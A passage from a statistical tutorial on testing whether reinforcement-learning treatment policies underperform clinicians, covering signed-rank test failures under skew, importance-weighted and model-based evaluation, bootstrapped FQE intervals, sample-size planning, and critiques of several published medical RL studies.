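| Signed-rank | signs and ranks | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Paired t | signs and sizes | 0.018 | 0.12 |

The learned policy now looks far worse, with a mean difference of −9.67, but the t-test no longer rejects the null hypothesis because the one extreme value increased the standard error by a larger factor than the size of the mean difference. The signed-rank test is unaffected because 70 gets the same rank that 7 did. This is the best reason to use it on returns, which may contain recording errors or a few extreme outcomes.

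*How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, in the magazine *Significance*, describes rank methods as safer but less efficient, because ranks carry less information than the original values. If the differences are normal, the signed-rank test needs only about 5% more cases than the t-test in large samples, compared with about 57% more for the sign test.

### Nine gains and one disaster

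The test's insensitivity to extreme values is dangerous when those values are real. Suppose nine of ten patients gain 1.0, 1.1, ..., 1.8 from the learned policy, while the tenth loses 30. The mean difference is $(12.6 - 30)/10 = -1.74$, so the learned policy does worse on average.

The loss is the largest difference and takes rank 10. The gains take ranks 1 to 9, which add up to 45. Of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, 43 give a loss rank sum of 10 or less, so the one-sided p-value for improvement is 43/1024, or about 0.042. At the 5% level, the analyst would report that the policy is better than the baseline. In a test for underperformance, the p-value would be 0.97. The results would be the same if the tenth patient had lost 1.9 or 30,000. With a loss of 1.9, the mean difference would have been +1.07.

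The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is +1.35, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. The sign test favours the policy even more, with a p-value for improvement of 11/1024, or 0.011. The t-test gives p-values of 0.70 for improvement and 0.30 for underperformance, so with ten patients it would not have detected the shortfall, but it would not have indicated an improvement either.

The signed-rank test correctly rejects its null hypothesis here, which is that the differences are symmetric about zero, because they clearly are not. However, this rejection does not show that the mean return has risen.

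More data can make the signed-rank test more likely to indicate an improvement when the mean return has fallen. Imagine a policy that gains about 1 point for 90% of patients and loses about 12 for the rest. Its mean difference is −0.3, but two randomly chosen patients both gain 81% of the time, so in a large enough sample the test will almost always indicate an improvement. Colas and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated the unpaired rank-sum test with a symmetric distribution and a skewed one that had the same median. The test detected a difference far too often, and the problem grew with the sample size. Tests of the mean also had too many false positives, about 10% instead of the intended 5%, when they compared a normal distribution with a more widely spread skewed one.

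Medical returns could easily have this shape, since a dosing policy might slightly improve blood pressure in most patients and occasionally cause a death. In the reverse case, with nine small losses and one gain of 30, the policy would fail the test even though its mean return is higher.

### Policies that researchers ran

Several researchers have run learned policies and compared them with the signed-rank test. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) used about 3,000 recorded trajectories to train policies for a robot arm to reach, slide a glass lid, lift the lid, and place it on a chopping board. They ran at least 12 physical trials of each policy. For the policies most important to their conclusions, they trained two more versions from other random seeds and collected 36 trials. They chose the signed-rank test because the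 scores might be skewed, and they rejected the null hypothesis of identical scores at p < 0.1.

On the sliding task, implicit Q-learning scored 0.77 on average and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 0.68 (p = 0.001). Implicit Q-learning also scored higher on the lifting task, 0.88 to 0.82 (p = 0.041). Behaviour cloning scored higher than the best of the other methods at placing the lid (p = 0.016). The team found no significant difference on the reaching task.

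Skewed scores do not invalidate the test under the null hypothesis that Zhou and colleagues used. If the two policies' scores are independent and identically distributed, their differences are symmetric even when the scores are skewed. But a rejection then only means that the distributions differ in some way that shifts the ranks. A bigger concern is that the lid started at random positions, and the team does not explain how they paired the two policies' trials. If the trials were not really matched, the rank-sum test would have been the natural choice. The 36 trials also came from only three training runs, so they are weaker evidence about a training method than 36 separate runs would be.

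These tests compared learned policies with each other. A hand-written controller had produced the training data, and its recorded trajectories averaged 0.82 at sliding and 0.95 at lifting. On each of the four tasks, the best policy trained on that task's data had a lower average than the controller. The team did not report a test of the policies against the controller, which is the comparison that matters for underperformance.

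The pairing is much clearer in a simulation of chemotherapy. Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, trained a policy on one average virtual patient to adjust each dose to measurements of the patient's bone marrow. They compared it with a fixed schedule that is optimal for the average patient. At each of three levels of variation, they tested both on the same 200 virtual patients, whose biological parameters differed from the average by up to 15%, 20% or 25%. Each treatment's score for a patient was the share it achieved of the best possible result for that patient.

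At the 15% level, the rank sum in favour of the learned policy was 14,681. With 200 pairs, the expected sum under the null hypothesis is 10,050, with a standard deviation of about 820, so the observed sum was 5.7 standard deviations above the expected value. Eastman and colleagues report a p-value on the order of $10^{-9}$, and smaller p-values at the other two levels.

They stated their hypotheses in terms of the two methods' median scores, but the signed-rank test concerns the centre of the paired differences, which need not equal the difference between the medians. At the 15% level, the medians differed by 0.011 and the means by 0.045, which suggests that the learned policy's advantage was concentrated in a minority of patients for whom the fixed schedule did badly. The learned policy did better on the mean, the median and the signed-rank test, so the conclusion does not depend on how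 the hypotheses were worded.

A very small p-value does not imply a large difference. Eastman and colleagues also tested a stronger comparison method, which copied doses from the most similar of 1,000 other virtual patients. At the 15% level, this method outperformed the learned policy with a p-value on the order of $10^{-5}$, but its mean advantage was only 0.007 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Researchers can easily add virtual patients, and with enough of them almost any real difference becomes statistically significant.

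Scheduling problems also supply natural pairs, because different methods can solve the same problem. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained policies to assign factory jobs to machines, using schedules produced by simpler methods. One set of training schedules came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its better solutions. Its schedules were on average 6.7% longer than the reference solutions. A policy trained on them produced schedules that were 13.1% longer than the reference when it built one per problem, and 6.4% longer when it built 100 and kept the best. The 6.4% result was 0.3 points better than the genetic algorithm's, but its standard deviation was 0.87 points. A signed-rank test on the differences for individual problems could check whether one particular trained policy does better than the genetic algorithm,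 but it would not account for variation between training runs.

### What offline studies have used instead

All of these researchers could run both policies on every case. In an offline comparison, one value in each pair would have to be a model's prediction. Published studies that use the signed-rank test this way are hard to find, and the practice does not appear to be standard.

Offline medical studies more often compare estimated averages. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes checking whether the 95% lower bound on the learned policy's expected reward exceeds the clinicians' average reward. Zhang and colleagues, who also studied steroids for sepsis, compared confidence intervals for the learned policy's value and the clinicians'. In one database, they estimated these values at 1.94 (interval 1.91 to 1.96) and 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87).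 In another, the estimates were 1.82 and 1.71. The intervals did not overlap in either database.

*HOPE* (2023), which covers off-policy evaluation for online teaching and healthcare, has the nearest equivalent to a paired test on offline estimates. Its method resamples the logged episodes with replacement (bootstrapping) and re-estimates each policy's value from every resample. A t-test then compares the mean estimates of two policies, such as a learned policy and an expert's.

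A test of this kind can give a p-value that is far too small if it counts every resample as an independent observation, because drawing more resamples doesn't add patients. In the earlier example with an estimated difference of −0.02 and a standard error of 0.05, the one-sided p-value was 0.34. A thousand resampled differences would centre near −0.02 and have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A t-test on them would divide that standard deviation by $\sqrt{1000}$ and produce a t-statistic of about −12.6, with a p-value of practically zero. The signed-rank test would also give a p-value of practically zero, since about 655 of the thousand differences would be negative.

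## Comparing an expected return with a single observed outcome

An analyst could form the pairs for a signed-rank test by matching each patient's observed return with a model's prediction for the learned policy, such as the FQE value of the patient's first state. But that prediction is an expected return, an average over everything that might happen to such a patient, while the observed return is a single draw from those possibilities.

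Suppose survival scores +1 and death −1, and 80% of patients of a certain kind survive. Their expected return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Even a perfect prediction of this return is 0.4 too low for the 80% who survive and 1.6 too high for the 20% who die. This violates the signed-rank test's assumption that differences are symmetric.

### An equally good policy that fails

Clinicians save 80 of 100 patients, and the learned policy would do exactly as well. The model correctly predicts 0.6 for each patient. Subtracting the observed returns from the predictions gives −0.4 for the 80 survivors and +1.6 for the 20 patients who died, and the mean difference is zero:

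$$\frac{80 \times (-0.4) + 20 \times 1.6}{100} = 0$$

The 80 small losses take ranks 1 to 80, or 40.5 each after averaging the ties, and their ranks sum to 3,240. The 20 large gains take ranks 81 to 100, or 90.5 each, and their ranks sum to 1,810. Under the null hypothesis, each sum would be about 2,525, with a standard deviation of 272 after the correction for ties. So $z$ is about −2.6, the one-sided p-value is 0.004, and the analyst would report that the policy underperforms.

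Most samples of this size would produce the same error. If the true survival rate is 80% and the prediction stays at 0.6, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis whenever 23 or fewer of the 100 patients die, which happens in about 81% of samples. With 400 patients, the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis in more than 99% of samples. With 1,000 patients, 800 of whom survive, $z$ is −8.2.

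The direction of the error depends on the survival rate. In every row below, clinicians treat 100 patients, the learned policy is exactly as good as theirs, and the prediction is correct, so the mean difference is zero.

| Clinicians save | Prediction | Survivors' differences | Other patients' differences | $z$ | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +1.6 | −2.6 | underperformance |
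| 60 | 0.2 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +2.5 | improvement |
| 40 | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −2.5 | underperformance |
| 20 | −0.6 | −1.6 | +0.4 | +2.6 | improvement |

This happens because the rank sums depend on how many pairs of patients have a negative average difference. At 80% survival, a pair's average is negative only if both patients survived, which is true of 64% of pairs. Once survival falls below about 71%, fewer than half of the pairs consist of two survivors, and the same kind of policy looks like an improvement. Survival was above that threshold among the sepsis patients of Gottesman and colleagues (79%) and below it in the main database of the steroid study by Zhang and colleagues (61%).

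The predicted value hardly affects the test result. If the policy would save 99 of the 100 patients instead of 80, the correct prediction is 0.98. The differences become −0.02 for the survivors and +1.98 for the others, but the ranks stay the same, so $z$ is still −2.6. An analyst would report that the policy does worse than the clinicians, even though it would prevent nearly every death.

### A worse policy that passes

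Now suppose clinicians save 20 of 100 patients and the learned policy would save 15. The prediction for each patient is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7, which is again correct. The differences are −1.7 for the 20 survivors and +0.3 for the 80 patients who died, and their mean is −0.1.

This time the 80 small differences are gains, so the rank sums swap and $z$ is +2.6. The analyst would report an improvement, although the policy would cause five more deaths per hundred patients. A policy that saved one patient in a hundred would get the same p-value.

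A t-test on the same differences gives a one-sided p-value of 0.11 for underperformance, which is inconclusive, although the mean difference has the correct sign. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the t-statistic is −4.0, which is strong evidence of underperformance, while the signed-rank test gives $z = +8.2$.

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, found the same growth in errors when he simulated paired comparisons of search engines. He drew 100,000 samples of each size from a skewed distribution with a mean of zero and tested them at the 5% level:

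| Sample size | False rejections, signed-rank test | False rejections, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.7% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

Both tests' error rates stayed close to 5% at these sample sizes when the distribution was heavy-tailed, discrete or had several peaks. They strayed from 5% when the distribution was asymmetric, and collecting more data does not make a distribution more symmetric. Urbano also measured the skewness of differences between real search engines, where zero means symmetric. It was below 1.5 in about nine in ten comparisons. The differences in the 80% survival example have a skewness of 1.5, and at 5% mortality the figure would be 4.1.

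### Changes that do not restore the test

A model that accurately predicts each patient's own risk helps very little. Suppose 100 patients have a 90% chance of survival and another 100 have a 70% chance, and deaths occur in exactly those proportions. The model predicts the correct expected return for each group, 0.8 and 0.4. The 40 patients who die still have the 40 largest differences, and $z$ is −3.5. If the model had predicted 0.6 for all 200 patients, $z$ would have been −3.7.

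Using the rank-sum test, which ignores the pairing, makes the problem worse. With 100 patients, all with a predicted return of 0.6, 80% of the observed returns exceed the prediction, giving a $z$ of about −8.1. The test responds to differences in spread, and here the predictions have none. A much smaller difference in spread can also lead it to reject the null hypothesis. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012) compared two skewed distributions with equal means and medians but standard deviations 10% apart. With 1,000 values from each, the rank-sum test rejected the null hypothesis in 99% of samples and the t-test in 5.1%.

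*The robusTest package* (2022) provides a corrected signed-rank test because the usual version is not always correctly calibrated for a median of zero. Better calibration would not fix this comparison. In the first example, the true median difference is −0.4 and 64% of the pairwise averages are negative, so a well-calibrated test of either quantity should reject its null hypothesis. But neither quantity shows whether the learned policy would save fewer patients.

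The analyst could restore symmetry by replacing each prediction with a simulated outcome, drawing +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Both values in a pair would then be single draws, and for an equally good policy a gain would be as likely as a loss. However, the simulation would add noise, and the p-value would change with the random draw. Any errors in the model would also affect the simulated outcomes.

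### Pairing with importance-weighted returns

Importance sampling pairs each observed return $G_i$ with a weighted return $w_i G_i$, giving a difference of $(w_i - 1)G_i$. The average of these differences is a valid estimate of $\Delta$, but their ranks are of little use. Gottesman and colleagues point out that most weights are zero for a deterministic policy unless it closely resembles what physicians already do. For a patient with zero weight, the difference is $-G_i$, which is just the patient's own outcome with the sign reversed.

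Suppose each of 100 patients needs one decision, and clinicians make the learned policy's choice in 10% of cases. The ten patients who received that choice get a weight of 10, and the other 90 get a weight of zero. Eighty percent survive in both groups, so the learned policy and the clinicians' policy are equally good.

| Patients | Number | Weight | Return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as the policy would, survived | 8 | 10 | +1 | +9 |
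| Treated as the policy would, died | 2 | 10 | −1 | −9 |
| Treated otherwise, survived | 72 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Treated otherwise, died | 18 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The differences add up to zero, but the rank sums are 1,583 for the gains and 3,467 for the losses, and $z$ is −3.6. Most of the gap between the rank sums comes from the 72 survivors whose treatment gives no information about the learned policy.

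If 20% of patients survive in both groups instead, $z$ becomes +3.6, which looks like an improvement. Scoring death as 0 instead of −1 then changes $z$ to −2.7. This harmless change in reward coding reverses the conclusion, even though the mean difference is zero throughout.

Tang and Wiens describe the usual remedy, which is to soften the policy so that small positive weights replace the zero weights. The differences are then close to $-G_i$ instead of equal to it, so the ranks barely change. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs against blood clots after a stroke, the weights of 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. In such a dataset, nearly all the ranks would belong to patients who contribute almost nothing to the estimate of the learned policy's value.

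### One model behind every prediction

A t-test on the mean difference between predicted and observed returns avoids the rank test's problem with symmetry, but it still treats patients as independent. The predictions all come from one fitted model, so if the model overestimates the return from a common treatment, it does so for every patient who would get that treatment.

Let the prediction errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the errors for any two patients have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error over $n$ patients is

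$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the analyst adds patients. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.25$ and 1,000 patients, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.1, equivalent to five deaths per hundred patients on the ±1 scale. An analyst who assumed independent errors would calculate 0.006. If the same model were evaluated on ten times as many patients, that estimate would shrink further, but the true standard deviation would barely change.

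The shared error also tends to favour the learned policy, because learning algorithms choose actions with high predicted values. Gottesman and colleagues allowed 25 combinations of drug doses. Suppose that in some state all 25 have a true value of 0.6 and the model estimates each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.8 on average. A policy that chooses that combination would seem to save ten more patients per hundred, even though all 25 are equally good.

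Rare actions are the most likely to have the highest estimate, since their estimates are the noisiest. In this example, an average over 10 patients has a standard error of about 0.25, compared with 0.025 for an average over 1,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an algorithm can even choose an action absent from the data, if the arbitrary initial value of its estimate happened to be high. The survey also describes experiments in which standard algorithms, trained on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced it, and the gap grew with the size of the dataset.

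The usual defence is pessimism. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends leaning towards caution where a decision's value is uncertain, instead of simply choosing the policy with the highest estimate. A second defence is to evaluate the policy on new patients. FQE does not pick the highest value itself, so if the analyst fits it to separate records, the lucky errors that shaped the policy don't carry over. This doesn't help if clinicians hardly ever took an action in the new records either.

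### The values in the steroid study

Zhang and colleagues took both precautions. They trained a policy to choose a daily steroid dose for up to seven days, using an algorithm that penalises actions poorly represented in the data. They split the 3,070 patients in the main database 80:20 and used the smaller part for FQE, which gave values of 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the clinicians.

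These values are hard to reconcile with the rewards. Survival scored +1 and death −1, and 1,185 patients died, so the average observed return was about +0.23. The team also tried a reward that added at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. Even if every patient had earned the maximum on all seven days, which is clinically unrealistic, the average would have been about 1.28, still below FQE's estimate of 1.84 for the clinicians.

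Either the model overstates the clinicians' value by at least 0.56 or the published values are on a different scale. The same problem appears in the external database of 372 patients, where the model's estimate is 1.71 and a generous upper bound on the observed average is 1.40. Comparing the learned policy's value of 1.94 with the observed average would have shown an advantage of at least 0.66, but the same method would have shown an advantage of at least 0.56 for the clinicians' own policy.

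The published intervals are also too narrow to cover the main sources of error. They extend about 0.025 on either side. The evaluation set had about 614 patients, and with 38.6% mortality, a 95% interval for their plain average survival score would extend 0.08 on either side. FQE can be somewhat more precise than a plain average because it pools information across patients, but a threefold gain would be surprising.

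Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the intervals. In both databases, the intervals are roughly as wide as they would be if the researchers had held the model fixed and measured only how its predictions vary between patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If so, the intervals reflect variation between patients but not uncertainty in the model, and the lack of overlap between the two policies' intervals would be weak evidence of a difference.

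The similar results across severity groups are another reason for doubt. In the main database, the estimated advantage was 0.093 for the least ill patients, 0.099 for the middle group and 0.092 for the most ill. This consistency, which the team treats as a check on robustness, could also come from an error that adds about the same amount to the learned policy's estimated value in every group. A real benefit would more plausibly vary with patients' risk of death.

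### An estimated death rate against an observed one

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, grouped patients by expected return and used each group's death rate to convert a policy's return into mortality, a measure clinicians use. Among 21,595 patients in one database, they estimated 12.1% mortality under the learned policy and reported an observed rate of 14.3% under physicians (p < 0.001).

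The reported interval for the learned policy runs from 12.07% to 12.13%. If that many patients had received the treatment and 12.1% had died, the interval would have extended about 0.4 points on either side, about 14 times as far. The reported standard deviation of 3.1 points presumably describes figures that were already averages, because individual outcomes at this death rate have a standard deviation of 33 points. If 3.1 points is the standard error of the estimate, the interval should run from about 6% to 18%, which easily includes the physicians' rate.

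Liu and colleagues obtained p < 0.001 for all three policies they compared with physicians, including one that chose ventilator settings at random. The baseline mortality of 14.3% is also uncertain. They report hospital mortality of 18.2% when describing the patients, and the difference between the two figures is larger than the estimated benefit.

### Predicting both policies and refitting the model

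A fairer comparison evaluates both policies with the same kind of model, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that some of the shared error cancels. Sonabend-W and colleagues do this in a Bayesian analysis, where they can run both policies through each model drawn from the posterior distribution. The variation across draws also shows how much the comparison depends on the model, at least among models of the assumed form.

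The cancellation is only partial. Clinicians' usual actions are well represented in the data, but the learned policy's may not be, so the model can overstate the learned policy's value by more. In the steroid study, the learned policy's advantage would disappear if the model overstated the clinicians' value by 0.56 and the learned policy's by 0.66.

Comparing two predictions per patient can also create false precision. Suppose the predicted values differ by 0.10 on average across 614 patients, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. A paired t-test gives a t-statistic of about 50. Patients' outcomes affect this calculation only through the fitted model, so the test only shows that this model favours the learned policy.

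To include the uncertainty in the model, the analyst has to fit it again on different data. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, do this by resampling. Applied to the difference between two policies, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw as many patients as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeping each patient's whole stay together.
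2. Run FQE from the beginning on the drawn patients, once for each policy.
3. Subtract the clinicians' value from the learned policy's to get $\hat\Delta^*$, and record $\hat\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimate from the original data.
4. Repeat at least a hundred times, and use the spread of the recorded errors to build an interval around $\hat\Delta$.

If $q_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the recorded errors, the one-sided 95% lower bound is $\hat\Delta - q_{0.95}$. With an estimate of 0.10 and a $q_{0.95}$ of 0.12, the bound is −0.02, so the analyst could not rule out a small shortfall. More resamples make the bound more stable but not tighter, whereas they can shrink the p-value from the t-test on resamples in *HOPE*.

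Resampling whole stays matters because the steps within a stay depend on each other. Hao and colleagues compared resampling whole episodes with resampling single steps in simple simulations. In a grid world with a cliff, the true 90% interval ran from −20.44 to −19.74. Resampling whole episodes gave −20.40 to −19.74, while resampling single steps gave −20.52 to −19.58, which is about a third too wide. In a simulated taxi task, resampling whole episodes came close to the true interval, while resampling single steps gave an interval more than 50% too wide.

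The method also accounts for the correlation between the two policies' estimates. In a sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues used neural networks to evaluate an optimal policy and noisier versions of it, and the correlation between the estimates fell as the policies grew further apart. When a learned policy departs a lot from clinical practice, subtracting the estimates therefore cancels less of their shared error, and the interval for the difference will be wider.

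Hao and colleagues reduce the computation needed to refit hundreds of models by building each resample from a smaller random subset of episodes, about the square root of the total in their main test. Their 90% intervals approached the intended coverage as data accumulated but were too narrow with 10 episodes, and they recommend more than 50. That figure is probably too low for hospital records, because in most of their experiments the behaviour policy was the target policy with 10% or 15% random actions mixed in, so the data contained many examples of what the target policy would do.

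The proof covers linear models and target policies fixed in advance. An analyst who estimates the clinicians' policy from the same records should re-estimate it in every resample, but the proof does not cover that case. The proof also requires that the chosen type of function can represent the exact result of every regression step. If it cannot, every refit can repeat the same bias, which would make the interval narrow but centered on the wrong value. Confounding also carries over to every refit, because each resample comes from the same records.

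A quick check is to compare the model's value for the clinicians' policy with their average observed return. Both estimate $V(\pi_b)$, so a gap much larger than sampling error means the model is wrong or the scales differ. In the steroid study, this comparison would have shown a discrepancy more than five times the reported benefit. A model that passes may still be wrong about the learned policy, since the check covers only the treatments that clinicians gave.

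## How many trajectories a test needs

With too few pairs, the signed-rank test cannot show that a learned policy underperforms, however badly the policy does. The one-sided p-value is smallest when the policy loses in every pair. With $n$ non-zero differences, that is one of $2^n$ possible sign patterns, so the p-value is $1/2^n$. This is 0.063 for four pairs and 0.031 for five, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five pairs. A two-sided test doubles the p-value and needs at least six.

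These minimums make a rejection possible but don't make it likely. With five pairs, the test rejects only if the learned policy does worse in all five. A policy that did worse on 80% of patients would produce that result in $0.8^5$, or 33%, of samples. If the analyst drops pairs with no difference, those pairs don't count towards the minimum. For example, if the return records only survival and two policies lead to the same outcome for 90% of simulated patients, the analyst would need about 50 patients to expect five usable pairs.

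### Power for a difference in mean return

To plan a larger sample, the analyst chooses the test's level, its power and the smallest shortfall $\delta$ that it should detect. For a one-sided test of a mean, the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power.

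If survival scores +1, death scores −1 and 80% of patients survive, the standard deviation of the return is $2\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.8$. Five more deaths per hundred patients would lower the mean return by 0.10, so the test needs $(2.487 \times 0.8 / 0.10)^2$, or about 396 trajectories. Two more deaths per hundred would lower it by 0.04, and detecting that takes about 2,470 trajectories.

This calculation treats the learned policy's value as known and the clinicians' average as uncertain. In practice, the clinicians' average comes from thousands of records and is fairly precise, while the learned policy's value is uncertain. The formula still applies, but 396 is then the number of patients whose treatment would have to follow the learned policy's recommendations. If both averages are uncertain and come from separate groups of equal size, each group needs about 790 patients.

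A simulator can greatly reduce the number of trajectories the comparison needs. When both policies treat the same simulated patients, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.9, about 80 pairs are enough to detect five more deaths per hundred.

For a non-inferiority test of a policy exactly as good as the clinicians, $\delta$ is the margin. With the reteplase trial's margin of 1.05 deaths per hundred, the formula gives almost 9,000 patients. All these numbers use a normal approximation. Bounds that hold for any distribution require more data, although Jiang and Li think strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

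The signed-rank test needs a somewhat different number of pairs from the t-test. If the differences have a symmetric density $f$ and the policy shifts them all by the same small amount, its efficiency relative to the t-test in large samples is

$$12\,\sigma^2 \left( \int f(x)^2 \, dx \right)^2 .$$

For normal differences, the signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test is $3/\pi$, or 0.955, so it needs about 419 pairs where the t-test needs 400. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the efficiency never falls below 0.864, which corresponds to 463 pairs. The worst case is a density shaped like an upside-down parabola. With heavy tails, the signed-rank test can need fewer pairs than the t-test. For the double exponential distribution, the efficiency is 1.5 and 267 pairs are enough. These figures don't help an analyst who compares predictions with ±1 outcomes, because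 the signed-rank test can give misleading results for such data at any sample size.

### Harms too rare to appear

A sample may also be too small to contain any case of a serious but rare harm. If none of $n$ patients suffers it, the 95% upper bound on its rate $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $3/n$. A rate of 3% is therefore compatible with seeing no cases among 100 patients. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the analyst needs about 3,000 patients with no cases.

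Only patients whose treatment matched the learned policy count towards $n$. In the vasopressin study, clinicians started the drug in the hour the policy recommended for 338 patients. If none of them had suffered a particular reaction, its rate under the policy could still be as high as 0.9%, no matter how many other patients were in the database.

Detecting an increase in a harm that already occurs takes more data. Suppose one patient in a thousand dies of a drug reaction under current practice, and the learned policy would double that rate. If the baseline rate is known exactly, a one-sided 5% test that counts these reactions needs about 8,000 patients for 80% power. A test of mean return would need almost a million, because one more death per thousand lowers the mean by only 0.002 and the other deaths add noise. So it makes sense to count known serious harms separately as well as include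 them in the reward.

### Effective sample size

Importance sampling gives trajectories unequal weights, so the number of records overstates how much information they contain. The usual correction is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) describes the effective sample size as the number of equally weighted observations whose mean would be as variable as the weighted mean.

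Suppose four of ten patients have weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the other six have weights of zero. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 42, so the effective sample size is $10^2/42$, or about 2.4. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about $0.8/\sqrt{2.4} = 0.52$, compared with 0.25 for an unweighted average of ten patients.

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one trajectory has all the weight, to $n$, when all weights are equal. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which applies the measure to language model training, notes that dividing the variance by the effective sample size is an approximation that requires the weights to be only weakly related to the quantity being averaged. When that holds, the effective sample size replaces $n$ in the power formula. Detecting five more deaths per hundred would then require an effective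 sample size of about 396.

Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of trajectories with a non-zero weight, which is four in this example. The formula's result never exceeds that count and is often far below it.

### Why long stays leave so little data

If a deterministic policy has a one-half chance of matching the logged action at each of 18 steps, only one trajectory in $2^{18}$, or 262,144, keeps a non-zero weight. An analyst who wanted 396 matching trajectories would need about 104 million logged trajectories.

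Policies that differ less from clinical practice keep more of the data. Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments with equal probability, and the learned policy gives one of them a higher probability. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action at one step, the effective sample size after $T$ similar steps is roughly $n / (\mathrm{E}[\rho^2])^T$. With 10,000 trajectories, this gives:

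| Learned policy's probability for its preferred treatment | After 1 step | After 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9,600 | 4,900 |
| 70% | 8,600 | 690 |
| 80% | 7,400 | 40 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 0.04 |

A value below 1 cannot occur in a real sample. It means that the 10,000 records would probably contain no match at all.

The sepsis test set of Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The team also tried a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action in each state, which is as close to practice as a deterministic policy can be, and it matched 167 patients.

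Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole dataset, because a short stay has fewer chances for a mismatch. The same selection made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than every other policy, including the physicians'. That policy matched only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

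### A sedation policy and three effective patients

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy to set the dose of the sedative dexmedetomidine every six hours to prevent delirium, an acute state of confusion common in intensive care. There is no agreed dosing rule for this use. The return was +1 at the end of the stay if the patient had avoided delirium and −1 if delirium occurred. The learned policy tended to recommend lower doses than clinicians gave.

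The team evaluated the policy on 2,531 admissions in Seoul, using five-fold cross-validation so that every admission served once as test data, and on 274 admissions in Salzburg. They used both fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling, with 95% intervals from resampling:

| Data and method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, FQE | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) |
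| Seoul, WIS | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) |
| Salzburg, FQE | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) | −0.436 (−0.474 to −0.402) |
| Salzburg, WIS | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | −0.251 (−0.355 to −0.139) |

In Seoul, FQE puts the learned policy 0.44 above the clinicians, but WIS puts it 0.76 below. The effective sample size for WIS was 3.33, or 0.13% of the admissions. At that ratio, an effective sample size of 396 would require about 300,000 admissions.

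The individual folds show how much the estimate depends on a few patients. WIS estimated the learned policy's value at 0.91, 0.62, 1.09, 0.36 and −0.90. Four of these estimates were above the clinicians' value, and the five average +0.41. The pooled estimate was nevertheless −0.475, probably because a few heavily weighted admissions in the last fold dominated it.

Some of these values are also impossible, because no patient's return could exceed 1. One fold's estimate was 1.09, and another fold's interval reached 5.34. The team may have normalised the weights separately at each step instead of once per stay, which can produce such values when stays differ in length.

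Discarding the WIS results and trusting FQE would be a mistake. For the clinicians' own policy, WIS amounts to averaging the observed returns, and it gave between 0.27 and 0.29 in every fold. FQE's estimates for that policy ranged from −0.57 to 0.44, although each had an interval extending only about 0.04 to 0.07 on either side. On the pooled data, FQE underestimated the clinicians' average observed return by 0.33, three quarters of the learned policy's apparent advantage. In one fold, FQE gave the two policies almost the same value.

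Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample sizes are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty, and they call for more evaluation before any prospective study. But they also count the Salzburg WIS result, which had an effective sample size of 8, as evidence of generalisability because the learned policy's lower bound of 0.005 was above the clinicians' upper bound. If an outcome affects 10% of patients, a sample of eight would include no patients with that outcome 43% of the time, and resampling those eight cannot add one.

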